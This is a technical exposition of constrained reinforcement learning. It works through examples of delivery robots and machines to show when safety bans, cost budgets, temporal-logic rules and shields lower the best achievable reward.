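Suppose each reward in the model is within η of the true one. The discounted total of any run is then off by at most η/(1 − γ), and so are V∗ and Q∗. A gap is the difference of the two, so it is off by at most 2η/(1 − γ). Strong compatibility therefore survives the error if every forbidden action has a gap above

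2η/(1 − γ)

in the model, because no such action can be optimal under the true rewards. The condition only has to hold in states that the agent can reach through permitted actions. An optimal policy for the true rewards begins with a permitted action, finds itself in one of these states, takes another permitted action, and so on.

In the route example with γ = 0.9 and c = 10, the ledge has a gap of 9 − 8 = 1, so the condition is 20η < 1, or η < 0.05. The true limit is higher because the formula allows for errors that continue forever, while the robot stops after at most two steps. The ledge could be worth up to 8 + η and the long route as little as 9 − η − 0.9η, so their order stays the same if η is below about 0.34. The general formula is safer for a task that never ends, and it becomes strict as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99 and a gap of 1, η must be below 0.005.

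Weak compatibility often depends on a tie, which any error in the reward might break. A lemma in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) shows that a policy that is optimal for one reward function loses at most 2η/(1 − γ) under another that differs from it by at most η. So if the model's rewards are within η of the true ones, a compliant policy that is optimal in the model loses at most this much under the true rewards, even if the rule is no longer weakly compatible. For η = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.2.

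### Budgets for expected cost

A budget for expected cost doesn't translate into a list of permitted actions, because whether the agent can afford an action depends on what it spends elsewhere. The standard tool here is the Lagrangian, which puts a price λ ≥ 0 on cost. Let Cost(π) be the expected discounted cost of π, d the budget and K the highest value within the budget, and define

L(π, λ) = V(π) + λ (d − Cost(π)),  D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

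An optimal Lagrange multiplier λ∗ is a price at which D is lowest. The budget is free exactly when zero is an optimal multiplier.

When λ = 0, the budget has no effect, so D(0) = V∗. When λ > 0, every policy within the budget has L(π, λ) ≥ V(π), so D(λ) is at least K. Strong duality means that the minimum of D equals K. The loss is then V∗ − K = D(0) − D(λ∗), where λ∗ minimizes D, and it is zero exactly when λ = 0 also minimizes D.

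Strong duality holds here because the problem is a linear program. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that one can describe a policy by the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and takes each action there, and that both the reward and the cost are linear in these frequencies. If some policy meets the budget, a best policy within the budget also exists, so a loss of zero means weak compatibility. Many papers also assume Slater's condition, that some policy stays strictly below the budget, but duality for linear programs doesn't need it. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) prove strong duality without the condition even for a class of average-reward problems that aren't linear programs, and use it only to bound the size of the multiplier.

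Take the route example with γ = 0.8 and c = 0, and allow 0.05 falls on average. The ledge is worth 9 and causes 0.1 falls, and the long route is worth 8 and causes none. A robot that takes the ledge with probability x earns 8 + x and falls 0.1x times on average, so the budget allows x = 0.5 and the best mixture is worth 8.5. The dual function is

D(λ) = max(9 − 0.05λ, 8 + 0.05λ).

The two expressions meet at λ = 10, where both equal 8.5. The optimal multiplier is therefore 10, not zero, and the loss is 9 − 8.5 = 0.5. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best compliant value rises with the budget, so raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.06 would raise that value by 0.1. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves a related bound: no policy can beat the best compliant one by more than λ∗ times the amount by which it exceeds the budget. The ledge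 exceeds the budget by 0.05, so the bound is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which equals the loss.

A positive multiplier from a solver doesn't prove that the budget lowers the best achievable return, because there may be several optimal multipliers. Suppose c = 5 and the budget is 0.1. The robot can then always take the ledge, which returns 8.5, and the budget doesn't lower the best return. But D(λ) = max(8.5, 8 + 0.1λ) is at its lowest for every λ from 0 to 5, so a solver might return 3. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) includes complementary slackness as a lemma: the multiplier is zero or the policy uses the whole budget. Here both are possible, so the lemma can't show whether the budget lowers the return. To find out, one has to compare D(0) with the lowest value of D.

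A more direct test, which needs no multiplier, is to remove all suboptimal actions and find the lowest and highest expected cost that a policy can have with the remaining actions. The budget is weakly compatible if the lowest cost is within it and strongly compatible if the highest is. Finding each cost is an ordinary optimisation problem of the same kind as the original. The test works even when the designer discounts costs and rewards at different rates. The Lagrangian calculation needs equal discount factors, as Wachi and colleagues note, because it folds the cost into the reward.

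The direct test also works for a cap on the probability of failure. In the original five-state problem, the probability that an optimal policy ever jumps ranges from 0, if it always takes the corridor, to 0.5, if it always takes the yard. A cap of 0.2 on the probability of jumping is therefore weakly compatible, and a cap of 0.6 is strongly compatible. A shield that enforces the cap still needs its own check, since it may be stricter than the cap.

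### Checking with less than Q∗

Schmalz and Jain show that Prop-U makes these deletions in time at most proportional to the number of state-action pairs multiplied by the largest number of outcomes an action can have. They still found it impractical on large problems because there are too many unsafe states to work back from. Their alternative, iPI, starts from a given policy and changes it only where it turns out to be unsafe.

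Finding Q∗ is the harder part. For a fixed discount factor, reward size and accuracy, value iteration finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of operations that grows polynomially with the number of state-action pairs, according to *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020). But the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment. Computing Q∗ also gives the designer an optimal policy, which is what the learning was supposed to produce. The full test is therefore mostly useful on small models, or for comparing many candidate rules on the same task, since Q∗ only has to be computed once.

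Bounds are often enough to establish strong compatibility. If an upper bound on Q∗(s, a) is below a lower bound on V∗(s), then a is not optimal in s. *Topological Value Iteration Algorithms* (2014) credits this principle to Bertsekas and notes that any valid bounds work. The value of any known policy, such as an existing safe controller, is a lower bound on V∗. In the route example with γ = 0.9 and c = 10, a controller that goes round has a value of 9. Suppose crossing the ledge also leads to unmeasured rewards that can't be worth more than 1 on arrival. Crossing is then worth at most 8 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 8.81, which is less than 9, so the designer can rule it out without measuring those rewards. Ruling out every forbidden action this way in every state that permitted actions can reach proves strong compatibility.

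Approximate values can also rule out actions. By a lemma in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026), if the estimated values are within ε of V∗ and an action's value computed from them is more than ε(1 + γ) below the state's estimated value, no optimal policy takes that action. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.019. Approximate values can't confirm an exact tie, so a designer whose rule depends on one needs exact arithmetic or must accept a bound on the loss.

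For weak compatibility it can be enough to guess a compliant policy π and verify it. Its values V^π follow from a system of linear equations, with no search for the best action. One then checks whether any single action, permitted or forbidden, would improve on them, that is, whether

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) > V^π(s)

for some action a in some state s that the agent could reach. If not, the performance-difference identity with V^π in place of V∗ shows that no policy beats π, so the rule is weakly compatible. If the largest improvement is ε, the loss is at most ε/(1 − γ).

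Letting π break the rule in states it never enters can help it pass the check. In the five-state problem, a policy that takes the corridor but would climb down from the ledge fails, because jumping improves on climbing down. The same policy passes if it would jump instead, and it still complies with the rule because it never reaches the ledge.

### What an abstract model can hide

Engineers often compute shields on a simplified model that keeps only what matters for safety. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* depends on the probability of breaking the rule, not on the task reward. The robust shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can work on a finite abstraction, which groups the states of a larger environment. Such a model may be enough to prove that the agent is safe, but it can't establish compatibility, because states that are equivalent for safety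 can differ in value. In the five-state problem, a safety model could merge the corridor with the door, since neither leads to the ledge. Its shield would still be correct, but the merge would remove the one-step delay between the two places and therefore the tie at the start.

Merging states can also make the shield stricter than the rule. If the model merges a stretch of ledge that has a railing with one that doesn't, the shield has to forbid both.

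When a model simplifies the environment by grouping states, the bound of 2η/(1 − γ) applies if all the states in a group have the same probability of moving to any given group and their rewards are within η of the model's. In that case, the model differs from the environment only by an error in the reward.

Missing transitions are more dangerous, because both tests depend on which outcomes are possible, however unlikely they are. Suppose the designer's map of the five-state problem shows the yard always leading to the door, but it actually leads to the ledge once in a hundred times. The rule passes the strong test on the map but fails it in the real building, where an optimal robot may take the yard and jump. If the corridor is closed, the map also gives the wrong answer for weak compatibility. In that case, keeping the shield gives up only 0.9² × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0081 of reward, but if the designer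 relied on the map and removed the shield, the robot would jump over people's heads in one run out of a hundred.

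## Where compatibility fails for other notions of a good policy

Under the tests for a known environment, a policy is good only if it exactly maximises the expected discounted reward. Designers often use a different standard. They may care about the long-run average reward, accept a nearly optimal policy, reward the agent for varied behaviour, or have to choose a policy before they know which environment it will face. A constraint that doesn't reduce performance by one of these standards can reduce it substantially by another, so anyone who assumes compatibility has to specify the standard.

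### Long-run average reward

For a task with no natural end, such as running a factory, a designer may prefer to maximise the average reward per step:

g(π) = the limit of E[ total reward in the first N steps ] / N as N grows.

Judging policies by their long-run average reward avoids a discount factor that may be artificial, as *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) notes. However, any finite total loss of reward leaves this average unchanged.

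Suppose a machine earns 1 on every step it runs. It can also dump its waste in a river, which the rule forbids. A dump takes two steps, earns nothing and leaves the machine unchanged. With discounting, the dump gives up 1 now and γ at the next step, so its action gap is 1 + γ. No optimal policy dumps, and the ban is strongly compatible for every γ. Under the average-reward criterion, however, the ban is only weakly compatible. A machine that dumps once earns N − 2 in N steps, and (N − 2)/N tends to 1, the same average as a machine that never dumps, so both policies are optimal. A machine that dumps at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on also averages 1, so an optimal policy can break the rule infinitely often.

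These policies need memory because their actions depend on whether the machine has already dumped or on what step it is on. If a memoryless policy dumps with probability p whenever the machine is running, it does so forever, and its average is (1 − p)/(1 + p), or about 0.98 for p = 0.01. The ban is therefore strongly compatible among memoryless policies. But restricting attention to memoryless policies doesn't help if the agent can take the forbidden action only in a state it never returns to, such as a start-up phase. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives a small environment in which all policies end up in the same place, so all of them are optimal on average, although only one of the two routes there is optimal when γ is close to 1.

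The failure is general in communicating environments, which Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, define as those where every state is reachable from every other under some policy. In a finite environment of this kind, no ban on an available action is strongly compatible with average reward:

1. The best average g∗ is the same from every state, because the agent can first travel to wherever the average is highest.
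2. Let the rule forbid action a in state s. An agent that chooses actions at random reaches s in a finite expected number of steps.
3. There it takes a, and from wherever it lands it follows a policy with average g∗.

The detour lowers the expected total reward by at most some constant C, however long the run. Over N steps, it lowers the average reward per step by at most C/N, which tends to zero as N grows, so the policy that takes the detour is still optimal even though it breaks the rule.

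The argument also covers a cap below 1 on the probability of ever breaking the ban, since this agent breaks it with certainty. It doesn't cover a limit on average cost, because a single dump adds nothing to that average. It also doesn't cover forbidden actions that may lead to a trap, since an environment with a trap isn't communicating. For example, if each dump had a 1 per cent chance of permanently wrecking the machine, dumping once would lower the average reward from 1 to 0.99.

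Weak compatibility, by contrast, becomes so easy to satisfy that a rule can meet it and still greatly reduce discounted value. Suppose a rule requires 1,000 inspection steps with zero reward before the machine starts. The rule doesn't lower the average reward, but with γ = 0.9 it removes practically all of the optimal discounted value of 10.

### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. Every finite MDP has such a policy. Turner restates the classical result that Blackwell-optimal policies are also optimal on average, though a policy can be optimal on average without being Blackwell optimal. Since the dump has a positive gap for every γ, no Blackwell-optimal policy dumps, and the ban is again strongly compatible.

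Using this standard changes compatibility only for some kinds of rule. Turner proves that for almost every reward function on states, optimal policies under the two standards visit each state with the same long-run frequency. A rule about where the agent spends its time is therefore usually compatible under both standards or neither, but a rule about single events may be compatible under only one.

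The threshold comes from a result by Smallwood, described in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021), that the range of discount factors splits into finitely many intervals, each with one policy that is optimal throughout. The route example with c = 0 has two intervals, with the ledge better for γ below 0.9 and the long route better for γ above it. A ban on the ledge is therefore strongly compatible with Blackwell optimality, although it lowers the optimal return by 1 at γ = 0.8. If a designer trains the robot with γ = 0.8, a proof of compatibility in the Blackwell sense does not show that the ban leaves the optimal policy for that discount factor unchanged.

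Veinott defined a series of optimality criteria between average and Blackwell optimality. The shortfall of a policy π at a given γ is V∗ − V^π. The policy is n-discount optimal if its shortfall divided by (1 − γ)ⁿ tends to zero as γ approaches 1. For n = −1, this is average optimality. A policy that dumps once has a shortfall of 1 + γ, which tends to 2, so it is n-discount optimal for n = −1 but not for n = 0.

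Some violations are ruled out only at a higher n. Suppose the machine can hold back a finished item and ship it one step late, which a second rule forbids. Doing this once has a shortfall of 1 − γ, which passes the standard for n = 0 and first fails at n = 1. The standard becomes stricter as n grows, and once n equals the number of states, it is equivalent to Blackwell optimality.

Blackwell optimality with any positive tolerance ε allows the dump again. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) studies environments whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in a certain set. It shows that a memoryless policy that fixes one action per state and is optimal for average reward is ε-Blackwell optimal for every ε > 0. The tolerance applies to returns multiplied by 1 − γ, which keeps them from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. One dump lowers this scaled return by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 −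 γ², which is below any given ε once γ is close enough to 1.

In a known environment, the designer can write each forbidden action's gap as a function of γ and check that it stays positive up to 1. For the ledge, the gap is 10γ − 9 + 0.1c once the long route is better. The task is harder for a learning agent because the threshold depends on unknown dynamics. Kazemi and colleagues explain that algorithms often approximate Blackwell optimality by setting γ close to 1, which works best when action gaps are large. But most of these algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

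### Policies that are nearly optimal

Training rarely finds an exact optimum, but action gaps limit how often a policy whose value is within ε of V∗ can break a strongly compatible rule. Suppose every forbidden action has a gap of at least Δ in any state the policy can reach. By the performance-difference identity,

ε ≥ V∗(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ gap(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≥ Δ × E[ Σ γᵗ 1(aₜ is forbidden) ],

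where 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted number of violations is therefore at most ε/Δ. No tighter general bound exists: with γ = 0.9 and c = 10 the ledge has a gap of 1, and the robot that crosses it five times in a hundred loses exactly 0.05.

The bound is on discounted violations. A violation at step t counts only γᵗ, so the bound limits late violations only weakly. With γ = 0.9, a machine that runs for 50 steps and then dumps forever loses only 0.9⁵⁰ × 10, or about 0.05. Over the first T steps, the undiscounted number of violations is at most ε/(Δγᵀ). With the same γ and ε/Δ = 0.01, this limit is about 0.08 violations for 20 steps and almost 2 for 50 steps.

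This loophole disappears if the policy must be nearly optimal after every possible history, not only at the start. At each moment, the expected loss from then on is at least Δ times the probability that the agent now takes a forbidden action, so that probability can never exceed ε/Δ. If the policy doesn't randomise and ε is smaller than Δ, the probability is zero and the policy obeys the rule. The machine that starts dumping at step 50 fails this requirement because it loses all of the remaining 10 from that point.

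An ε-optimal policy is usually defined as one that is close to optimal from every state, as Turner notes. But he rescales the tolerance to a loss per step, because total values often diverge as γ approaches 1, and this rescaling weakens the protection. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.03 per step allows a total loss of almost 3, more than the 1.99 lost by a dump. A designer who relies on the bound has to express ε and Δ on the same scale.

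Strong compatibility from the start state doesn't guarantee a positive Δ, because a forbidden action may be optimal in a state that optimal policies avoid. In the five-state delivery problem, suppose the way to the yard takes one step longer. The yard route is then worth 7.29 and the corridor 8.1, so no optimal policy goes through the yard, and the ban on jumping from the ledge is strongly compatible. But the jump still has a gap of zero, so a slightly suboptimal robot that strays into the yard may jump without any further loss.

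The bound then has to come from the gap of the action that leads astray. Let Δ now be the smallest gap of any suboptimal action in the states that optimal policies can reach. Under strong compatibility, the agent must take such an action no later than its first violation. If it does so first at step t, it loses at least γᵗΔ, and all its violations from then on have a discounted total of at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). The expected discounted number of violations is therefore at most

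ε / (Δ(1 − γ)).

In the delivery problem, the first wrong turn lowers the expected return by 0.81. A policy within 0.05 of the optimum therefore enters the yard with a probability of at most 0.05/0.81, or about 6 per cent, and ends up on the ledge half as often. If the rule permits no violations, leaving the shield on is better than relying on a small ε.

### Policies paid to stay random

Many learning algorithms pay the agent a bonus for randomness so that it keeps exploring. The usual measure is entropy, −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), which is zero if the policy always takes the same action in state s and highest if it gives all actions equal probability. The algorithm adds α times the entropy to the reward at each step. The optimal policy for this combined objective has the form

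π(a | s) proportional to exp( Q_α(s, a)/α ),

where Q_α is the value of taking a first and acting optimally afterwards, including future bonuses. An exponential is never zero. The policy therefore gives every action a positive probability, and no ban on an action it might face can be even weakly compatible.

In the route example with γ = 0.9 and c = 10, the long route is worth 9 and the ledge 8. The robot makes only this one choice, so it can collect a bonus only there. It crosses the ledge with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(1/α)), and banning the ledge lowers the combined objective by −α ln(1 − p).

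| Weight of the bonus, α | Probability of crossing the ledge | Loss of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.063 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.0000045 |

A lower α reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. With α = 0.1, the robot crosses the ledge about once in 22,000 deliveries, and a busy warehouse might make that many in a year.

The loss in the table comes entirely from the reduced bonus. With α = 0.5, the robot earns an average task reward of 8.88 without the ban and 9 with it. If the designer uses the bonus only to aid training, the task reward is the right quantity to check, and the ban is strongly compatible by that measure.

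The simplest repair is to remove the forbidden actions before training and calculate the entropy over the permitted ones. The agent still explores, but only among actions the shield allows. If the rule caps the probability of failure rather than banning actions, a smaller α may be enough. To keep the probability of a fall below 1 per cent, the robot must cross at most one time in ten, which requires α to be at most 1/ln 9, or about 0.46.

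### Choosing before the environment is known

An agent that doesn't know its environment can assign a probability to each possible environment. A policy that maximises the average value under these probabilities is Bayes-optimal. It may take actions that no optimal policy would take in any of the possible environments, because those actions can gather information that an agent that knew its environment would already have.

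Suppose an agent picks A or B once. A and B are equally likely to be the right pick, which gives a reward of 1, while the wrong pick gives 0. The agent can also look first, which takes one step, gives a reward of −0.1 and reveals the right pick. With γ = 0.9, looking and then picking correctly has a value of −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8.

| What the agent knows | Best value without looking | Value of looking first | Loss of a ban on looking |
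|---|---|---|---|
| A is right | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B is right | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Each is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A ban on looking is strongly compatible with both known environments, where looking has a gap of 0.2. But when the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, the ban lowers the achievable value by 0.3, which is more than a third of it. A designer who ran the tests for each possible environment separately would miss this loss and approve the ban.

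Whether the ban is compatible also depends on how unsure the agent is. If the agent believes A is right with probability p, and p is at least one half, picking A at once is worth p. The ban lowers the optimal value by 0.8 − p when p is below 0.8 and leaves it unchanged when p is higher. At exactly 0.8 the two options are worth the same, so the ban is weakly compatible.

The opposite error is also possible. With p = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent picks A without looking, so a ban on picking B is strongly compatible with the Bayesian standard, even though it rules out the only rewarding choice if B is right.

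To get the correct result, the designer can make the agent's belief part of the state and run the same tests on the larger problem. In the example, the start state becomes "A and B equally likely", where looking is the only optimal action, and a ban on looking removes it. If the ban has to stay, providing the information in a permitted way reduces the loss. If consulting a written record took one step and carried a penalty of 0.15, it would be worth 0.75, and the loss would fall from 0.3 to 0.05.

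Checking the rule against each environment separately is enough when a single policy, using only what the agent can observe, is optimal in every environment the agent considers possible. No policy can have a higher average value than this one, and any policy with the same average value must also be optimal in each environment. So if the rule is strongly compatible with each environment, every Bayes-optimal policy complies. No single policy is optimal in both environments of the look example, because the first move would have to be A in one and B in the other. Traps make information even harder to obtain, because the agent may not survive the actions that would reveal it.

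### Rules that something must keep happening

The rules so far forbid something or limit how often it happens. A rule can also require something to happen eventually or infinitely often. Suppose the machine must be serviced infinitely often, and each service takes one step and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, a machine that is never serviced earns 10. One serviced on every 50th step earns about 0.006 less, and one serviced on every 100th step earns about 0.00003 less. Every compliant policy earns less than 10, but the loss can be made as small as we like by servicing the machine less often, so the rule is compatible in the limit but not weakly compatible.

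Such rules are ω-regular constraints, meaning that a finite automaton can check them by reading an infinite run. Every rule in the usual temporal logic is an ω-regular constraint. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) proves that for discounted rewards there may be no best policy among those that satisfy such a constraint with probability 1.

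In their counterexample, the agent starts at a base. It can visit a reward state, which pays 1 and leads back to the base, or go to a goal state, where it stays forever and earns nothing. The rule says that it must eventually reach the goal. An agent that makes k visits to the reward state and then goes to the goal earns

γ(1 − γ²ᵏ) / (1 − γ²).

With γ = 0.9, this is 4.16 for k = 10 and approaches 4.74 as k grows. Only an agent that never goes to the goal earns 4.74 exactly, and it breaks the rule.

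A violation of a ban always occurs within finitely many steps, so if policies that obey the ban converge, their limit obeys it too. This is not true of a requirement to eventually reach a goal. Policies that reach the goal later and later approach a policy that never reaches it, and no finite part of that policy's run is enough to establish the violation.

Zeitler and colleagues also show how to get within any ε > 0 of the best value that the rule allows. Their method removes every state from which the agent can't satisfy the rule with probability 1, along with every action that might lead to such a state. It then finds the policy with the highest discounted reward in what remains. The agent follows this policy for n steps, then switches permanently to one that satisfies the rule. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching lowers the value by at most γⁿ/(1 − γ), so 66 steps are enough for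 γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The calculation takes polynomial time.

A memoryless policy can also do this if it may randomise. In the counterexample, an agent that goes to the goal with probability 0.01 on each visit to the base gets there with certainty and earns 4.50. If that probability is lowered to 0.001, the agent earns 4.71. A memoryless policy that doesn't randomise has to go to the goal immediately and earns nothing.

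This construction gives a test for compatibility in the limit. Under discounting, an ω-regular rule has the same loss as its safety part, which bans entering states from which the agent can't satisfy the rule with certainty. The designer therefore only needs to run the weak test on that ban. If some optimal policy never enters those states, the full rule is compatible in the limit, whatever else it requires. For rules about past events, the state has to include the automaton's memory.

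### The same rules under average reward

Changing from discounted to average reward can repair this failure or make it much worse.

| Rule | Discounted reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never dump | Strong | Weak only |
| Service the machine infinitely often | In the limit only | Weak only |
| Eventually go to the goal, which pays nothing | In the limit only | Incompatible; loss 0.5 |

A machine that is serviced at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on still averages a reward of 1 per step, so an optimal policy now satisfies the service rule. Finite losses defeat strong compatibility for a ban, but they help here. In any finite communicating environment, an agent can interrupt an optimal policy less and less often to make the required visits without changing its average reward. But the agent at the base earns 0.5 per step by alternating between the base and the reward state, and 0 per step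 once it has reached the goal. Delaying its arrival at the goal doesn't help, because the average depends on what happens after the delay.

Kazemi and colleagues build a learning method for the favourable case. They consider absolute liveness rules, whose satisfaction doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the run. In a communicating environment, such a rule is satisfied with probability zero or one. Their method maximises the average reward among the policies most likely to satisfy the rule. Adding the automaton's memory to the state can destroy the communicating property, so they design the combination to preserve it.

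Memoryless policies may still only approach the optimum. If the machine goes in for service with probability q at each step, its average is 1 − q, which never reaches 1 because q must be positive. Even constraints on averages can cause this. Suppose a guard must spend at least half its time in each of two rooms and earns 1 on every step except when it walks from one to the other. A memoryless guard that leaves each room with probability q averages 1 − q, but with q = 0 it never leaves the first room and so violates the constraint. A guard with memory can stay for 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 steps and so on, which divides its time equally in the long run and averages 1. Yu and colleagues explain that in weakly communicating environments, the visit frequencies that memoryless policies can produce form a polytope with some boundary points missing, which is why their paper defines the best constrained value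 as a supremum.

### Shields that steer towards a goal

A shield against unsafe states only has to block actions. A rule that something must keep happening needs a shield that also pushes the agent towards it. *Follow the STARs* describes one that adjusts the probabilities of a policy that has already finished training. It computes a strategy template from the map of possible transitions, without using the rewards or the transition probabilities. The template marks three kinds of action:

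- The shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero.
- Some actions may occur only finitely often. The shield lowers the probability of such an action by β each time the agent has used it.
- Other actions form groups, and an agent that keeps returning to a group's states must keep using some action from the group. The shield raises the probability of these actions by β for each visit on which the agent used none of them, and resets the count when it does.

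The shield then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, removes actions at or below a threshold θ and rescales again. Suppose the trained machine chooses service with probability 0.01, and β = 0.01. After 99 steps without service, the probability of service has risen to about 0.5. With θ = 0.1, service becomes certain after 890 steps at the latest.

The reward standard affects how close the shielded policy stays to the optimum. The guarantees apply to an optimal policy, perturbed slightly if necessary so that every action has positive probability. They give conditions under which, for any ε > 0, some choice of β and θ keeps the loss caused by shielding below ε.

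| Reward | Rule | Condition on the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted | Any ω-regular rule | The agent can satisfy the rule from every state |
| Average | Visit a given set of states infinitely often | As above, and every state is reachable from every other |
| Average | Any ω-regular rule in parity form | As above, and from every odd state the agent can reach a higher even one |

A parity rule gives each state a number and requires the highest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. Any ω-regular rule can take this form, though this may require adding states. The last condition ensures that the agent can always make up for visiting an odd-numbered state.

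The proof for discounting works because a small β hardly changes what happens in the first few hundred steps, and later rewards contribute little. The average-reward proof instead shows that the shield's interference per step can be made arbitrarily small. The counterexample with the goal state satisfies the first row's condition but not the second's, because no path leads back from the goal. This matches its loss of zero under discounting and 0.5 under average reward.

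If the agent can't satisfy the rule from every state, *Follow the STARs* suggests training it only within the states where it can. The guarantee then holds only relative to the best policy that stays within those states, so the designer has to check separately how much reward the agent loses by staying there.

When the conditions for average reward hold, policies that randomise over all actions satisfy these recurrence rules without a shield, because they eventually reach every state. This includes the entropy-regularised policies that break every ban. But such policies may visit the required states extremely rarely. *Follow the STARs* compares its shield with adding random noise to the policy, in an experiment on 383 random grids with 100,000 steps in each. At similar average rewards, the shielded robot visited the required region much more often. A larger β led to more visits and less reward,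 and the trade-off was steeper when the region lay far from the rewards.

### Adding a deadline

A policy can technically satisfy the rule even if it postpones service for a million steps, or for longer than the machine will exist. The experiments with the shield used only average rewards for a related reason, because with discounting the rule can be enforced weakly at first and strongly later, when rewards hardly count. If the designer wants service within a useful time, the rule should include a deadline.

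A finite run can violate the rule "at least one service in every 50 consecutive steps", so a best safe policy exists. That policy schedules each service exactly at the deadline.

| Deadline | Loss of discounted value, γ = 0.9 | Loss of average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 steps | 0.59 | 0.1 |
| Every 50 steps | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Every 100 steps | 0.00003 | 0.01 |

The loss is now positive, but the designer knows its size and can decide whether the service is worth it.

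Tight deadlines can reduce the reward far more than this. Zeitler and colleagues trained a simulated aircraft that follows a leader and receives a reward of 1 for each step on which it uses an experimental controller. The rule required it to reach a target region before the end of a fixed-length episode. Without the rule, the best policy received 78 per cent of the maximum reward but reached the target safely in only 2 per cent of episodes. With a penalty for missing the target, the same algorithm succeeded in all test episodes and received 53 per cent. In a second scenario with obstacles, the success rate rose from 20 to 100 per cent while the reward fell only from 94 to 89 per cent. The researchers designed these tasks so that the rule and the reward would conflict, and the figures are for the policies that training found, which may not be optimal.

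## What to do when the constraint and the reward conflict

If a constraint lowers the best achievable return, the designer can change the reward so that the best policy complies, loosen the constraint, or keep both and accept the lower return. Changing the reward makes sense if the reward leaves out a real harm, such as that caused by a fall. Loosening the constraint makes sense if the constraint, or the shield that enforces it, is stricter than safety requires. Accepting the lower return makes sense if the harm is hard to quantify, or if the reward only roughly captures what the designer wants.

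The size of the loss helps in choosing whether to change the constraint or the reward. In the route example with γ = 0.8 and c = 0, banning the ledge loses 1 unit of reward and prevents 0.1 falls per delivery, a loss of 10 units for each fall prevented. The ban is too strict if a fall does less harm than that, and the reward doesn't fully account for the harm if a fall does more.

### The penalty at which the conflict ends

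The ban is weakly compatible when the penalty for a fall is c = 90 − 100γ, where the two routes tie, and strongly compatible when the penalty is larger. For γ = 0.8 the threshold is 10, which is also the optimal Lagrange multiplier for a budget of 0.05 falls. The two numbers agree because a multiplier λ subtracts λ for every expected fall, as a penalty does, and a robot will mix the two routes only if they tie. If the reward already subtracts 5 per fall for repairs, the designer has to add only another 5 to reach the threshold.

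For a ban, the dual function is max(9 − 0.1λ, 8), which is at its lowest for every λ from 10 upwards, so any penalty above 10 also works. For the budget of 0.05 falls, the dual function is at its lowest only at λ = 10. The robot always crosses the ledge below 10 and always goes round above it, although the budget would let it cross half the time. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two routes has the same value after the penalty, so an optimiser may return a policy that falls twice as often as the budget allows. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *Safe Value Functions* and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks where some risk is allowed.

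A penalty doesn't recover the lost reward. With c = 12, the ban causes no loss under the new reward, but the parcel still arrives a step later and earns 8 instead of the 9 possible under the old reward. The penalty has changed the reward used to measure the loss. That is an improvement if the new reward describes the designer's aims better. Otherwise, it is only a way of finding the best safe policy.

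### Why a finite penalty can be enough

Massiani and colleagues call a value function safe if all its optimal policies avoid failure whenever failure is avoidable, and are also the best policies among those that do. In the terms used here, the ban on failure is then strongly compatible with the penalised reward, from every state where the agent can still obey it. They prove that a finite penalty always achieves this under the following assumptions:

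- The environment is deterministic, and failure ends the run.
- Rewards are bounded and discounted, and optimal policies exist.
- Once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within T steps, whatever the agent does.

The proof compares staying in the region where failure is avoidable with leaving it. An agent that stays can secure a fixed return that doesn't depend on the penalty p, because it never incurs the penalty. An agent that leaves will fail within T steps. Before failing it can collect at most a fixed amount of reward, and the penalty reduces its return by at least γᵀp, measured from the moment it leaves. For a large enough p, leaving is therefore worse than staying, and every optimal policy stays. Policies that never fail incur no penalty, so their ranking is the same under the penalised reward as under the original.

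Raising p further is harmless in this theory because it only lowers the value of states the agent already avoids, but the threshold can be high. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula in *Safe Value Functions* gives a sufficient penalty of about 23 for T = 10 and about 2,100 for T = 50. The penalty grows with T because of the factor 1/γᵀ, which offsets the agent's discounting of a failure T steps away. The paper therefore recommends penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain. In the ledge example, that means penalising the robot when it slips rather than when it hits the ground.

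A more patient agent usually needs a smaller penalty, but not always. In one of the paper's examples, a robot receives a reward of −1 per second during a five-second drive to the far end of a shelf, and +1 per second during a one-second fall if it jumps off. The robot discounts rewards by a factor of e^(−1/τ) per second, so a larger τ means a more patient robot. The penalty threshold is 59 for τ = 0.2 and 4.3 for τ = 2, but it rises to 5.4 for τ = 10. At τ = 10, the robot gives more weight to the negative rewards over the whole drive, which favors jumping off.

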